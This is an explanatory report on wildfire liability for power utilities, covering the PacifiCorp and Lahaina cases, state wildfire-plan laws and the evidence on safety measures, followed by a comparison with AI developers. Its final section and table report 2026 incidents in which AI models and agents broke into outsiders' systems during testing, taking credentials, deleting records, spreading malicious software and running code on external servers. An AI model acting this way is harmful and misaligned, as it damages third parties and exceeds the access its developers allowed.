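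Residents brought a class action against PacifiCorp on behalf of the owners of more than 2,000 properties damaged by four fires, some over 100 miles apart. The judge split the case into two phases. A jury would first decide whether PacifiCorp was liable to the whole class and how much it owed 17 named plaintiffs. The other class members would have to prove their own losses in later trials.

The plaintiffs accused PacifiCorp of failing to inspect its lines, clear vegetation, or cut the power even after it knew that wires had fallen. In 2023 the jury found the company grossly negligent, meaning that its conduct fell far below reasonable care, and awarded punitive damages equal to a quarter of the plaintiffs' other damages.

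Further juries then decided damages for small groups of class members. By the time an appeal court stopped the process, 201 plaintiffs had won $1.25 billion, an average of $6.2 million each, according to Claims Journal's *Berkshire-Owned Utility Lauds Oregon High Court's Expanded Review of Wildfire Suit* (2026). If all of the more than 2,400 plaintiffs received the same average, PacifiCorp would owe about $15 billion. These first plaintiffs may not be typical, but Berkshire has estimated that the liability could reach tens of billions of dollars, Insurance Journal reported. PacifiCorp has separately agreed to pay $575 million to settle wildfire claims in Oregon and California.

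### Why the appeal court reversed the verdict

In April 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the verdict in *James v. PacifiCorp* (2026) because of one sentence in the trial judge's instructions. He had told jurors they could "assume that the evidence at the trial applies to all class members". The plaintiffs' lawyers had taken the sentence from a California model instruction and repeated it in their closing arguments.

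The sentence mattered most for the Santiam Canyon, the largest of the four fire areas at about 71 square miles. A fire started by lightning was already burning to the northeast and later swept through the canyon. The plaintiffs said PacifiCorp's lines had started a dozen or more fires in the canyon before the lightning fire arrived. They argued that these fires burned some homes directly and forced firefighters to evacuate, leaving other homes unprotected from the lightning fire. PacifiCorp admitted starting one of the canyon fires but blamed embers from the lightning fire for many of the others.

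The appeal court held that evidence about a fire on one road did not necessarily apply to a house miles away or in another part of the state. It found enough evidence of causation for a jury to consider, and sent the case against PacifiCorp back to the trial court. It did not decide whether the four fires belonged in a single class, or whether the plaintiffs could recover noneconomic damages, which compensate for suffering rather than financial loss.

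*PacifiCorp wins victory in Oregon wildfire lawsuit* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that the decision put more than 160 scheduled damages trials in doubt. The survivors appealed, and the Oregon Supreme Court heard arguments on 3 November. OPB reported that many justices seemed sceptical that the instruction had confused anyone, since jurors had filled out a separate verdict form for each fire. But on 20 November the court widened its review to every error alleged in the appeal, including the judge's decision to allow a class action. It set deadlines in early 2027 for written arguments, and the damages trials remain on hold.

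### What proving fault cost

California utilities want a negligence standard because they expect to owe less under it. The Oregon case suggests that a careless utility may not owe less. Jurors who have heard weeks of evidence about a company's failings may be more willing to award large sums for suffering. For comparison, Southern California Edison's payment programme values the loss of a destroyed home in the Eaton fire at an average of $1.95 million, before subtracting insurance. The comparison is rough, because the Oregon figure comes from contested verdicts and Edison's comes from its own formula.

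The latest delay, though, arose mainly because the appeal court objected to the way the plaintiffs had proved causation. Even under California's strict liability rule, they would have had to prove which fire burned which house, although they would not have had to prove that PacifiCorp was at fault for leaving the power on.

Survivors also may not be able to rely on Berkshire's wealth. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so if the damages exceed what PacifiCorp is worth, Berkshire could let it fail. In terms of Shavell's model, the assets at risk are PacifiCorp's unless Berkshire chooses to add its own.

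### The Lahaina settlement

On 8 August 2023 a fire destroyed most of Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and killed 102 people. Investigators traced it to Hawaiian Electric's broken power lines. Many of the company's 60,000 poles were leaning and near the end of their expected life, according to Enlit World's *Utility on the hook for $2bn in Maui fire settlement*. The company's own documents described the poles as built to "an obsolete 1960s standard".

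These facts would have helped survivors prove negligence, but the case never reached a verdict. On 2 August 2024 Hawaiian Electric (2024) announced that it and six other parties would pay more than $4 billion to settle all the claims, without admitting liability. The others were the state, Maui County, a landowning school trust, a land company and two telecommunications firms. Hawaiian Electric's remaining share was $1.916 billion, which it would pay in four yearly instalments of $479 million.

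The agreement nearly collapsed because insurers wanted to bring subrogation claims against the defendants. Hawaiian Electric had little reason to pay survivors $2 billion if insurers could then sue it for more. The company therefore would not pay anyone unless the insurers' claims were resolved, according to Insurance Journal's *Hawaiian Electric Finalizes $2 Billion Maui Fire Settlement* (2024).

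In February 2025 the Hawaii Supreme Court ruled that insurers could not sue the defendants directly, according to the Associated Press (2025). They could seek reimbursement only from the money their customers received. In California, by contrast, PG&E's insurers negotiated a separate $11 billion in cash. The Hawaii ruling made it possible to settle for a fixed total, but survivors and insurers had to share that money.

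Some insurers appealed, and the last appeal did not end until 2026. Hawaiian Electric paid its first instalment 32 months after the fire, on 10 April 2026, according to Hawaiian Electric Industries' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

### How Hawaiian Electric avoided bankruptcy

The settlement saved Hawaiian Electric from bankruptcy partly because others, including the state and the county, had to pay about half the total. Taxpayers therefore bore some of the cost. Paying in instalments also gave the company time to find the money. It funded the first payment by selling new shares in September 2024, according to *Hawaiian Electric Industries makes first $479 million wildfire settlement payment*. Its parent company also sold American Savings Bank to strengthen its finances.

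PG&E had also issued shares to pay for its fires, but it gave many of them to the victims' trust. Hawaiian Electric's parent sold shares to investors and paid in cash, so survivors did not have to wait for the share price to rise. Survivors still depend on the company staying solvent, because the last instalment is not due until 2029. If Hawaiian Electric went bankrupt before then, they would probably have to claim the unpaid part alongside its other creditors.

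Existing shareholders lost value when the company issued new shares, but some also received compensation. Several investors had sued over allegedly misleading statements about the company's fire precautions, and in January 2026 its parent agreed to pay shareholders $47.75 million, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiian Electric, shareholders agree to nearly $48M settlement over Maui fires* (2026). Such lawsuits give managers a reason to describe their precautions accurately, though not necessarily to take more of them.

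### Hawaii's 2025 law

Hawaiian Electric told legislators that it also needed protection from future lawsuits to restore its credit. On 1 July 2025 Governor Josh Green signed Act 258, which let the company issue bonds that its customers repay through a charge on their bills, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Governor enacts securitization measure* (2025). This arrangement, called securitisation, lowers the cost of borrowing because lenders rely on a charge that customers must pay rather than on the utility's weakened finances. The state intended the money for work to reduce fire risk, not for the Lahaina settlement.

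The same law requires the state's utilities commission to set the most each utility may have to pay for a future catastrophic wildfire. Legislators had planned to set the limit themselves, but a late amendment gave the task to the commission. The chairs of the two consumer protection committees, Jarrett Keohokalole and Scott Matayoshi, strongly opposed that change. According to the Hawaii Public Utilities Commission's *Act 258*, the rules for the limit are still in draft and will cover economic damages.

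A liability limit low enough to keep Hawaiian Electric out of bankruptcy would also weaken its owners' incentive to prevent the worst fires. If the commission sets the limit above what the company can pay, the limit will barely affect the company's incentives or reassure lenders.

Hawaii's limit also differs from California's cap, which restricts what a utility repays to a fund after victims have been paid. Act 258 ordered only a study of such a fund, and the commission delivered that study in December 2025. Without a fund, any loss above the limit would fall on survivors and their insurers. The state's consumer affairs department, DCCA (2025), had advised legislators that it was uncertain whether a fund would improve the utility's credit rating, or by how much.

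### Laws that protect a utility with an approved plan

PacifiCorp also serves Idaho, Utah and Wyoming, and after the Oregon verdict it asked Idaho's utilities commission to limit its liability in that state. The commission refused in 2024. Boise State Public Radio (2024) reported that the commission saw no public benefit in limiting the liability of a monopoly that provides a public service, even if the limit excluded cases of negligence. In 2025 Idaho's legislature gave utilities a different form of protection, tied to a fire plan.

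Wyoming and Montana passed similar laws in 2025, and Utah passed one in 2020. An Illinois bill would set up a comparable system for AI developers. All four western laws require a utility to describe its fire precautions in a plan and submit it for approval.

| State | Who approves the plan | What the utility gains | What defeats the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | The state commission, or a cooperative's own governing body | No finding of negligence under the state's wildfire liability law, and limits on damages | For negligence, a plan that did not address the fire's cause, or unfinished work where it began. For the limits, having no approved plan or materially departing from it |
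| Idaho | The state commission. Cooperatives and city utilities may choose to apply | A presumption that it was not negligent | Failure to carry out the plan reasonably, or evidence strong enough to rebut the presumption |
| Wyoming | The state commission, for cooperatives too. The law excludes city utilities | No liability for ordinary negligence in matters the plan covers | A substantial failure to follow the plan that caused the damage, or gross negligence, malice or criminal intent |
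| Montana | The state commission, a cooperative's board, or a city council | No strict liability, and a presumption that it acted reasonably | Failure to substantially follow the plan where the fire began, or other evidence of carelessness |

Utah and Wyoming also excuse a utility from some work that it could not do because it was denied access to land or given access too late.

In each of these states, the commission must evaluate a plan's merits. The Utah Legislature's *Wildland Fire Planning and Cost Recovery Amendments* (2020) requires the commission to find that a plan is reasonable, serves the public interest, and appropriately balances its cost against the risk of fire. Wyoming's test is almost identical, and Montana's is similar but does not separately require the plan to be reasonable. Idaho's commission must consider how far a plan "adequately minimizes wildfire risk".

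However, none of these tests sets a measurable level of safety. The laws mostly list subjects that a plan must cover, such as inspections, tree-trimming and when to turn off the power. They do not specify, for example, how strong a wind the poles must withstand or how many fires a utility's equipment may start in a year. How demanding a plan is therefore depends on the regulator or, when a cooperative in Utah or Montana approves its own plan, on the cooperative.

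The western laws can prevent victims from recovering at all, while California's safety certificate affects only who bears the cost after victims have recovered from the utility.

### Utah's damages limits and customer-financed fund

Utah went further in 2024. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Fire Fund* (2024) limits damages for suffering to $100,000 for a fire survivor with no physical injury and $450,000 for an injured one, with adjustments for inflation. The limits do not apply to wrongful death. For burned property, a utility pays the cost of restoring it or the fall in its market value, whichever is less.

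The law also lets a large utility build a fund through a surcharge on its customers' bills. The surcharge is capped at $3.70 a month for an average household, and the fund could reach about $1 billion, according to the Salt Lake Tribune (2024). The fund covers economic damages that exceed the utility's insurance, but only for fires in Utah, so Utah's customers cannot be made to pay for the Oregon verdicts.

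Each year, the utility must pay the first $10 million of these uninsured claims with its shareholders' money. Suppose a fire would cause $500 million of economic damage above the insurance limit, and a precaution would cut the fire's yearly chance from 2% to 1%. The precaution would be worth $5 million a year to society, but only $100,000 a year to shareholders if the fund paid everything above $10 million.

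Utah's check on the use of the fund is much weaker than California's prudence review. Customers can challenge a settlement payment, but they must prove that it was imprudent, and the utility never has to return more than 10% of its shareholders' investment in local power lines. A payment to satisfy a court judgment automatically counts as prudent. A utility that lost a negligence trial could therefore charge the damages to its customers, while one that settled might have to defend the amount. This gives a utility some reason to refuse a fair settlement and go to trial.

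### The case for these laws

Finney reports that Judy Boyle, who helped carry Idaho's bill in the House, argued for it by citing California fires that could bankrupt utilities and the large verdicts in Oregon. Oregon's fires also affected other states. PacifiCorp's insurance bill rose from $10 million to $125 million in a year, and regulated utilities usually pass such costs to customers.

The Montana Legislature added that a utility, unlike an ordinary business, must serve everyone. A utility cannot refuse to run a line to a house in a dry forest, so legislators thought it unfair to hold it liable for every fire on that line. The Idaho Legislature's *Wildfire Standard of Care Act* (2025) gives the more practical reason that a utility should know before a fire which precautions the state expects.

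That is a good reason. Ten years after San Diego Gas & Electric's 2007 fires, California's commission decided that following common industry practice had not been enough. With an approved plan, a company knows in advance what it must do, and it has a strong reason to comply if doing so lets it avoid all liability.

In the earlier example of a $10 billion fire and a company worth $2 billion, the company would pay up to $40 million a year for a precaution that met a negligence standard, twice as much as under strict liability. It would also pay up to $40 million if the precaution were part of a plan that gave it complete protection from liability.

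### When compliance replaces care

If the plan omits the same precaution, the company gains nothing by taking it, because following the plan already removes its liability. The company usually knows its own equipment better than the regulator does, so it may see dangers that the plan missed, but it has little financial reason to act on them or to propose a more demanding plan next time.

Idaho's law comes closest to letting a utility meet its duty of care simply by following its wildfire plan. Under the *Wildfire Standard of Care Act*, an approved plan "shall establish the electric corporation's duty" to the public. Survivors may try to rebut the presumption that a compliant utility was not negligent, but it is unclear how, since the plan defines the utility's duty to them. They have a better chance in Montana, where they can still show that a reasonable utility would have done more.

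Wyoming's law usefully withholds protection from conduct that a utility's wildfire plan does not cover. This gives the utility a reason to write a broad plan, but not a strict one. A single vague sentence about inspections might bring every inspection under the law's protection.

The outcome then depends largely on who can prove that a utility departed from its plan, and how soon. In Utah, anyone who wants the damages limits removed on that ground has 180 days after the fire to ask the commission to investigate. Investigators took 19 months to identify the cause of the Eaton fire in California, so the deadline could pass before survivors know which part of the plan was relevant. In Montana, a court deciding whether a utility complied with its plan cannot consider evidence of what the utility actually spent on it. An underspent tree-trimming budget could point to neglect, though it wouldn't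 prove it.

Regulators also have a reason to accept a modest plan. The same commissions approve these plans and set electricity prices, and stricter precautions raise those prices. California has issued safety certificates to utilities with deficient plans, which suggests that the risk of lax approval is real.

Had these laws applied to PacifiCorp in the Oregon fires, much could have depended on the wording of its plan. Survivors could have shown a clear breach if the plan required the company to cut the power at a certain wind speed, but proving one would have been much harder if the plan left the decision to managers. In Wyoming, survivors could still have relied on gross negligence, which the Oregon jury found. But Montana's law does not allow a finding of gross negligence against a utility that substantially followed its plan where the fire began. In either state, survivors who had lost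 their homes but had no claim for injury or death could not have recovered anything for their suffering.

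## Whether liability made power lines safer

California's utilities have run their lines differently since 2017, and PG&E's equipment now starts far fewer fires. It is harder to say how much of that is due to liability, because regulators, a criminal court and investors were pressing the companies at the same time. PG&E also introduced its most effective measure after the Wildfire Fund had reduced what its shareholders could lose.

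### The measures and how well they work

Most of the damage starts with a branch or tree touching a bare wire. A utility can clear the trees, insulate the wire, or bury it. It can also turn the line off before dangerous weather arrives, which California calls a public safety power shutoff.

Fast-trip settings, a newer method, make existing protective equipment more sensitive on days of high fire risk, so that it cuts the current within a tenth of a second of a fault. In 2007, by contrast, equipment at San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) kept restoring power to a faulty line. PG&E tried fast-trip settings on about half of its lines in high fire threat districts in 2021 and used them on all of those lines from 2022.

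In *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs in the Electric Power Sector*, Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025) measured what PG&E's efforts achieved. They studied 767 circuits, or branches of the local network, with about 25,000 miles of line in high fire threat districts. They trained a statistical model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to estimate each circuit's daily chance of starting a fire, given the weather, terrain and equipment. This let them compare circuits that faced the same danger but had received different treatment.

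For tree clearing, the researchers compared circuits that got extra clearing with equally risky circuits that did not. They could do this because PG&E had failed to send its crews to the most dangerous circuits first. For fast-trip settings, they compared high-risk days before and after PG&E introduced the settings.

| Measure | Fewer fires started by vegetation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% (likely range 67–90%) | Sudden outages, averaging 137 minutes per affected customer in 2025 |
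| Clearing trees to 12 feet from the line instead of 4 | 48% (likely range 3–73%) | Repeated work, because trees grow back |
| Covered wire | Not estimated, because PG&E had installed too little | Construction, though cheaper and faster than burying |
| Preventive shutoff | Assumed to be 100% while the power is off | Long outages, averaging 56 hours in PG&E's 2019 shutoffs |
| Burying the line | Assumed to be 100% | $2.3–5.6 million a mile |

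Warner and colleagues estimate that without these efforts, vegetation would have started 4.5 times as many fires in high-hazard areas in 2022 and 2023. Fast-trip settings account for about 80% of the reduction. They also cost much less per building saved than burying lines, which costs less than extra tree clearing.

The fast-trip estimate depends on comparing similar days, and it falls to 58% when calmer days are included. It could also be too high if PG&E made other improvements in 2022 that the researchers did not measure, such as better inspections. But even 58% is large for a measure that mostly uses equipment already on the poles.

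### Fewer ignitions, but not reliably smaller losses

PG&E's own counts are consistent with this. Its equipment started 57 reportable fires in high fire threat districts in 2025, according to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026), the fewest since records began in 2015 and 58% below the 2019–2021 average. The company mainly credits shutoffs and fast-trip settings, not its construction work.

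The CPUC reports that power lines and other electrical equipment started about 9% of California wildfires from 2012 to 2021 and about 6% from 2022 to 2024, but cautions that weather strongly affects these figures. Southern California Edison's record is less encouraging. Its equipment started about 120 fires a year over the decade to 2024, according to Carrier Management (2025), and ThePrint reported that the number rose in 2024.

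Most of these fires are tiny, because a utility must report any fire that spreads more than a metre from its equipment. The total damage depends on the few that escape control. PG&E's Camp Fire destroyed about 18,800 buildings in 2018. Its Kincade and Dixie fires, in 2019 and 2021, destroyed fewer than 1,700 combined. Edison's Eaton fire destroyed more than 9,400 in January 2025, although the company had spent years covering its wires.

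PG&E had no catastrophic fire in 2025. For 2026, the CPUC's *SED Staff Wildfire Investigations* lists five utility reports of incidents potentially linked to wildfires between April and mid-July. Three of the reports came from Edison. The list does not establish the cause of any of the fires.

Losses come from so few fires that a decade of data isn't enough to show a trend. Even the number of PG&E fires that burned at least 10 acres in high fire threat districts rose from 4 in 2023 to 11 in 2024, then fell to 1 in 2025. Ignition counts are a better measure of a utility's precautions, but they give a fire in an empty valley the same weight as one above a town.

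### Liability and the other pressures on utilities

The study of PG&E's lines shows which precautions worked, but not why the company took them. Strict liability had applied to private utilities since 1999, and PG&E had done little in response. In 2012, the commission asked PG&E to consider whether it needed a fire prevention plan. The company decided it did not and submitted a six-page summary of its precautions. The commission had no wildfire prevention specialist on its staff from 2008 to 2018, according to *Case study safety standards on California utilities*.

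That history suggests that liability alone was not enough. It is an imperfect test, though, because before 2017 a utility could reasonably expect its customers to pay. That year the commission refused to let SDG&E recover its fire costs from them, which made the threat to shareholders much more credible.

Utilities soon faced other pressures too. After the 2017 fires, the legislature required them to produce detailed fire plans, with the first due in 2019. PG&E was on criminal probation until January 2022, and its shareholders had lost nearly 90% of their investment. Executives' bonuses at Edison also depend partly on how many fires its equipment starts.

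Malloy (2023), in *Essays in Public Economics*, tried to isolate the effect of the 2017 refusal. He studied SDG&E, the only one of the three large utilities already allowed to use preventive shutoffs. If the refusal changed the company's behaviour, shutoffs should have increased on circuits with some risk of fire, but not on those with almost none.

Malloy estimates that, after the refusal, the daily chance of a shutoff rose by 5.6 percentage points more on the riskier circuits than on the others, adjusting for weather. SDG&E had almost never used shutoffs before then.

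The wine country fires of October 2017 are another possible explanation. They came only weeks before the refusal and would have made any utility more cautious about its riskiest lines, no matter who paid for the damage.

Malloy's other test uses the wind. On one day the wind may blow from a power line towards a town, and on the next towards open country, so the property at risk changes while the line stays the same. Using data from all three companies for 2018–2020, he found that shutoffs became about twice as likely when the buildings downwind would cost 10% more to replace, an increase of roughly $680 million. (He gives the increase as 100% in one place and 130% in another.)

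This is good evidence that utilities consider how much damage a fire could do. It is weaker evidence that liability is the reason, because a company that cared only about public safety would also cut the power sooner if more homes were in danger.

A better test would compare power lines that face similar fire danger under different liability rules. PacifiCorp runs lines under strict liability in California and under a negligence rule in neighboring Oregon, so researchers could compare its precautions and ignitions per mile in the two states under similar weather.

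California's city-owned utilities face the same strict liability as PG&E but do not belong to the Wildfire Fund, so comparing them with utilities that do could also help isolate the fund's effect. The comparison would have to account for most city-owned utilities being small and urban.

The new state laws on wildfire plans could allow another comparison. Stanford Law School's *The Laws That Hold Utilities Liable for Wildfires are Changing* lists eight states that adopted standards for such plans within about a year, some of them tied to protection from liability. Researchers could check whether ignitions change after a state offers that protection, provided the state counts small fires consistently. No published study appears to have made any of these three comparisons.

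### The preference for burying lines

PG&E plans to replace about 8,000 miles of overhead line with 10,000 miles of buried line. At the commission's estimated cost per mile, this would cost $23 billion to $56 billion. Warner and colleagues calculate that fast-trip settings and shutoffs can reduce risk by the same amount with little or no burying, for about $30 billion less. Once those measures are in place, burying lines costs roughly four times as much per building saved, because much less risk is left to remove.

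A utility has a reason to prefer expensive construction over changing the settings on existing equipment, because it earns a return on construction and nothing extra for changing settings. Warner and colleagues cite research finding that regulators often set this return 1 to 5 percentage points above what investors require.

Suppose burying a mile of power line costs $3 million and shareholders provide half the money. The excess return would be worth between $15,000 and $75,000 to them in the first year, or between $150 million and $750 million if the utility buried 10,000 miles at once.

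Both companies earn a return on construction, but PG&E has buried far more line than Edison. By August 2025 Edison had covered more than 6,000 miles of wire and buried only 48. PG&E had buried 945 miles and strengthened another 1,557, partly with covered wire. The choice between covering and burying must therefore also reflect other things, such as terrain and PG&E's history of disastrous fires.

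Liability, like the return on capital, may encourage utilities to spend more. The commission argues that utilities try to prevent nearly all ignitions, at extraordinary cost to customers, because a single fire could ruin a utility. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rewiring Risk* blames strict liability for excessive spending on the grid, and Legal Planet's *$75k and a Dead Bird* (2026) argues that the current system probably distorts utilities' decisions.

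Resources for the Future's *Contributing Factors Responsibility and Liability in California's Wildfire Disasters* argues nearly the opposite. It says utilities cannot afford to eliminate every fire, citing a judge's 2019 safety plan for PG&E that the company said could cost $150 billion. Since utilities also owe damages even when they act responsibly, the paper argues, strict liability does not reward them for partial improvements.

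This argument is wrong for a company that can pay its debts, because a precaution that halves the chance of a fire also halves the expected damages, even if some risk remains. The argument is stronger for measures that limit a fire's size. If a $20 billion fire would ruin a company, it gains nothing by reducing the damage from $60 billion to $30 billion.

The simplest explanation for overspending is that customers pay for the precautions. Until 2025, the state's safety regulator approved fire plans without considering their cost, and the commission often did not review the spending until years after the work was done. Senate Bill 254 now requires the commission to examine a plan's forecast costs before the safety regulator gives final approval.

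It also makes utilities report the cost of each ignition they avoid, according to Legal Planet's *California Wonders if it is Doing Wildfire Risk All Wrong* (2025). That should expose some poor choices, but the cost of each building saved would be a better measure because it would favour work on lines near towns.

Burying power lines still makes sense in some places, especially on the most dangerous stretches. Fast-trip settings leave about 18% of the risk, and a buried line stays safe without anyone having to predict the weather.

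### Cutting the power too often

A utility that turns off a line in high wind avoids the risk of an enormous bill and gives up only some revenue. Its customers may lose refrigerated food, a day's business, or power for medical equipment. The Manhattan Institute's *Playing with Fire* calls shutoffs "low-cost insurance" for the utility.

In Malloy's model, the company compares its expected fire damages with its own lost income and ignores the rest of electricity's value to customers. It therefore cuts the power more often than is best for society. Shutoffs also reduce the benefit of making a line safer, because a line that is off during the worst weather is less likely to start a fire whatever its condition.

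Vilgalys (2023), in *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*, compiled the companies' reports. The table counts a customer again for each shutoff.

| Customers cut off | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 47,000 | 1,988,000 | 646,000 | 80,000 |
| Southern California Edison | None recorded | 197,000 | 236,000 | 118,000 |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 21,000 | 45,000 | 93,000 | None recorded |

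Whether these shutoffs were excessive depends on the value of the lost electricity. Malloy uses estimates ranging from $0.22 per kilowatt-hour, the retail price, to $76.11. At those values, a 56-hour outage would cost a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours a month between about $8 and $2,900.

Malloy concludes that the 2017 change left society worse off in the short run, by between $17 million and $7 billion. But he values avoided damage at the cost of replacing buildings, so his calculation leaves out deaths. The benefit of preventing one fire like the Camp Fire could exceed even $7 billion.

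A 2020 study by Abatzoglou and colleagues, cited by Malloy, also provides some evidence of overuse. It found that PG&E cut the power in 2019 more often than its published weather thresholds implied, although differences in weather modelling could explain the result. PG&E says its 31 shutoffs over seven years prevented 1,442 cases of damage or hazards that could have started a fire. Not every case would necessarily have started one, and far fewer would have led to disasters.

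The burden of the shutoffs was also uneven. Vilgalys found that two of the three utilities used shutoffs more often in poorer areas, even after he allowed for weather and population. At SDG&E, Malloy found the largest increases in neighbourhoods where the highest share of customers relied on electricity for medical needs. Even if the total number of shutoffs was reasonable, these customers may have needed more help than they got.

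### What customers paid

Customers of the three companies paid $35 billion in wildfire-related costs from 2019 to 2024, according to *Protecting Californians from Wildfires* (Serizawa, 2025). The figure includes prevention, insurance and customers' contributions to the Wildfire Fund. Serizawa directs the Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the commission.

It does not measure what safety cost. The commission says it authorised about $40 billion of wildfire costs for the same years, but that the companies had collected only $14.2 billion for prevention. The totals evidently depend on what each office includes and when it counts a cost. Customers pay for tree clearing roughly when it is done but for buried lines over decades, so much of the construction cost has yet to appear on their bills.

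By the end of 2024, fire prevention cost an average PG&E household about $31 a month, or 15% of its bill. Fire liability, including insurance and the fund, cost another $10. Those amounts exclude the company's higher borrowing costs.

### Whether the fund made utilities less careful

An analysis for the California Legislature describes the fund as ten years of insurance while the utilities made their equipment safer. The fund and the cap on repayment created a risk of moral hazard, because they gave shareholders less reason to insist on the safety improvements.

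PG&E's record shows no sign that the fund had a large effect. The company joined in 2020, began using fast-trip settings the next year, and then reduced its ignitions sharply. Ignitions might have fallen further without the fund, but the fund did not stop PG&E from adopting a very effective precaution.

The decline in shutoffs is harder to interpret. PG&E cut off 96% fewer customers in 2021 than in 2019, which would make sense if the fund had made the company less worried about causing fires. But milder winds, better forecasts, or equipment that let the company turn off smaller areas could also explain the drop. PG&E may have been using shutoffs too often in 2019, so some of the decline could have been an improvement even if the fund caused it.

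These are also poor places to look for moral hazard, because customers pay for the work. A utility that skips it saves its shareholders little, and may lose them a profit if the work is construction. PG&E was also on probation when it introduced fast-trip settings, and its shareholders could still lose billions of dollars if the commission found the company imprudent.

Moral hazard is more likely in routine work that outsiders can't easily check, such as careful inspections and small repairs. The company keeps any money it saves by underspending on this work, and a missed defect may not cause a fire for years.

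Some weaknesses of this kind remain. Energy Safety, California's wildfire safety regulator for utilities, recommended in its *SB 254 Resiliency Study Submission to the California Earthquake Authority* that companies replace critical equipment before it fails. It also wanted workers and companies to be able to report hazards without punishment. A California Senate hearing paper lists a similar option from the fund administrator's study, a confidential reporting system with legal protection. Such a system could help where liability discourages people from recording a danger because the record might later become evidence against their employer.

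None of this shows that the fund caused the neglect. The worn hook that started the Camp Fire and the idle line suspected in the Eaton fire had both been in place for decades before the fund existed. To find out whether the fund made such neglect worse, researchers would need to compare inspection and repair records from before and after 2019, ideally alongside those of city-owned utilities outside the fund, but nobody appears to have done so.

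## How an AI developer differs from an electric utility

California could make a utility's customers share its losses, review its conduct after a fire, and keep it running through bankruptcy because all large utilities have customers who cannot leave and fixed equipment that a state agency can inspect. Frontier developers lack most of these features. No published work appears to make the full comparison, so the consequences in the last column are inferences.

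| Condition | Electric utility | AI developer in late 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, regulated prices, duty to serve | The commission sets prices, and customers have no other supplier | Customers can switch, and the developer sets its prices and can refuse business | A developer cannot count on customers to share its losses |
| Cause traceable to one device | Investigators look for a broken hook or a fallen wire | The best evidence is usually in the developer's own logs | Liability depends on developers keeping logs and handing them over |
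| One operator | The company owns, maintains and switches its lines | Developers, other businesses, users and people running downloaded copies may all contribute | The law has to choose who pays |
| Known safety measures | Tree clearing, covered wire, fast-trip settings, shutoffs | Isolation and monitoring help, but nobody can make a model reliably safe | An approved plan can cover only part of the danger |
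| Regulator with power to inspect | The commission can examine lines and records | Access depends largely on the company's consent | A prudence review would rest on the company's own account |
| Bounded losses with a history | Many past fires, the worst costing tens of billions of dollars | No catastrophe so far and no clear upper limit | Nobody can price the risk from experience |

### Customers who can leave

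California's courts extended inverse condemnation to private utilities because the utilities held monopolies, used delegated public power and could spread losses through their prices. None of this describes an AI developer, so a strict liability rule for AI would need a different justification.

The Wildfire Fund can rely on its surcharge because customers must buy power from the same company whatever it charges. If an AI developer raised its prices to pay for a disaster, customers could move to a rival that had not caused one. Its shareholders would therefore bear more of the loss than a utility's do. That should make them more careful, at least until the loss exceeds what the company is worth.

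A developer can also turn customers away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for the US Defense Department, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Montana's legislators thought it unfair to hold a utility liable for every fire on lines it had to run, but that argument doesn't apply to a company that chooses what to release and to whom.

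An AI developer's freedom to decide which models to train and how widely to release them strengthens the case for liability over regulation alone. Safety rules alone do not stop a company from doing too much of a dangerous activity. This matters little for a utility, which has a duty to serve, but it matters more for a developer.

### Whether frontier AI is an essential service

California kept PG&E running because millions of people had no other source of power. Whether an AI developer deserves similar treatment depends on which services would stop if it closed and how soon a rival could replace it.

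A partial test came in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). It is hard to imagine a government deliberately leaving a region without electricity for that long. Even PG&E's much shorter shutoffs in 2019 caused serious problems for people who depended on medical equipment.

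The test was incomplete, because Anthropic and its rivals kept operating. Customers would also differ in how quickly they could replace a closed developer. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters could open an account elsewhere the same day, but a business that has built software around one model would have to adapt and retest that software, which might take weeks.

Government users may need the longest to switch models. In June, the Defense Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude in classified systems. That month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the department's dispute with Anthropic, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

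On this evidence, frontier AI as a whole may be becoming an essential service, but no single developer is essential yet. That could change if rivals lacked the computing capacity to take on a failed developer's customers, or if one event shut down several developers at once. For now, a government that wants to keep the service available has less reason to protect an AI developer that caused a disaster than an electric utility that did.

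### What happened in 2026

Several developers' models broke into outsiders' computer systems in 2026, mostly during routine testing and training. None of the incidents was a catastrophe. The main sources on Anthropic's incidents are its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a fuller account published that September. OpenAI described its largest incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

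| Model | Who was harmed | How the cause came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. The model took login credentials and user data, and deleted records | Anthropic searched its logs in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems that installed malicious software. One was a security company, whose database the model then entered | The same search |
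| An OpenAI research agent | Services Australia, whose Medicare statistics portal the agent entered in June | OpenAI reviewed its logs and emailed the agency in September |
| OpenAI's test agents | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers in July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later |

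In exercises, Anthropic's models had to break into a pretend company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Mythos 5 published its malicious software on a public site that programmers use, where the software stayed for about an hour. Anthropic found two more incidents, one with an unreleased model and one with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

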